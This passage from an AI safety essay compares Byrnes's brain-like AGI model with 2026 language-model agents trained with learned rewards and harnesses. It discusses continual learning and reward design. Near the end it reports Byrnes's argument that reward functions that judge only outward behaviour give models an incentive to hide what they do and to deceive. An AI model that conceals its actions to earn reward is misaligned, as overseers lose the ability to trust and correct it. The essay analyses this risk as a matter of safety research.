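Perhaps nobody will ever build a brain-like AGI. Marblestone accepts that if large language models are sufficient for AGI, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model.

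The language-model agents of 2026 get their goals differently. Developers first train a network to predict human writing, which teaches it a wide range of human behaviour. They then use reinforcement learning to select the behaviour they want. In the most familiar method, a second network learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. A commenter on Byrnes's post about reward functions notes that developers also write descriptions of how a model should behave and have another language model turn them into a reward. In the fighting agent's terms, most of this reward is f(x), so designers can't find its limits by reading the code.

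Agents also take direction from a harness, the ordinary software that surrounds the model. It can set an objective, check the results and determine when the agent stops. A harness is usually small and readable, so in that respect it meets the conditions for a good steering part better than a learned reward does. But it can only instruct the model and check its work. How the model carries out the instructions still depends on its training.

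*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes giving such agents an internal drive, separate from their reasoning, that would determine what they continued to pursue. An agent would gradually ignore cues that had stopped being useful, and would explore more when familiar behaviour failed. This would bring language-model agents closer to Byrnes's two-part model. However, the proposal is untested, and the drive would be harder to inspect than the harness because it would need training in many environments and could go on adapting after release.

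Byrnes replies that language models are not AGI, because none could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue over several years without human help. He thinks they behave fairly well because they imitate people, but that imitation also prevents them from going far beyond what people already know. He therefore expects companies that want to go further to return to reinforcement-learning agents, and he argues that the methods that make language models safe will not work on those agents.

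Some leading researchers agree that language models need more than scale. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, who recently left Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks progress again depends on new research ideas. But neither view implies that the next systems will resemble brains. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years but adds that it might come earlier or later than that, so no arrival date would contradict his forecast.

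His claim about imitation has little bearing on models that also learn in other ways. The commenter who described rewards based on written rules points out that reinforcement learning plays a growing part in training recent language models. Byrnes says in *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* that his warning about deceptive machines would apply equally to language models whose competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. As the role of reinforcement learning grows, it matters less for safety whether a system began as a language model.

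Founding a company is also a very demanding test. An agent could do a lot of useful or harmful work without being able to run a business alone for years.

Language models may also eventually keep learning after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a disagreement about how soon this will happen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers continual learning a major bottleneck that will take more than a few years to solve, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suspects it is easier than it seems. If Amodei is right, developers will face the problem that makes Byrnes doubt the value of a careful upbringing, because a model could drift away from the behaviour they tested.

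The problem Byrnes identifies with penalties for lying doesn't depend on a brain-like design either. He argues that almost every published reward function, including those for language models, responds only to outward behaviour, which gives a model an incentive to hide what it does. Chen and Macosko see another weakness in that developers usually add the reward to a network they have already trained, whereas evolution gave the brain many opposing drives that keep one another in check. Language models may therefore need better reward functions even if brain-like AGI never arrives, but this doesn't show that developers should look for them in the hypothalamus.
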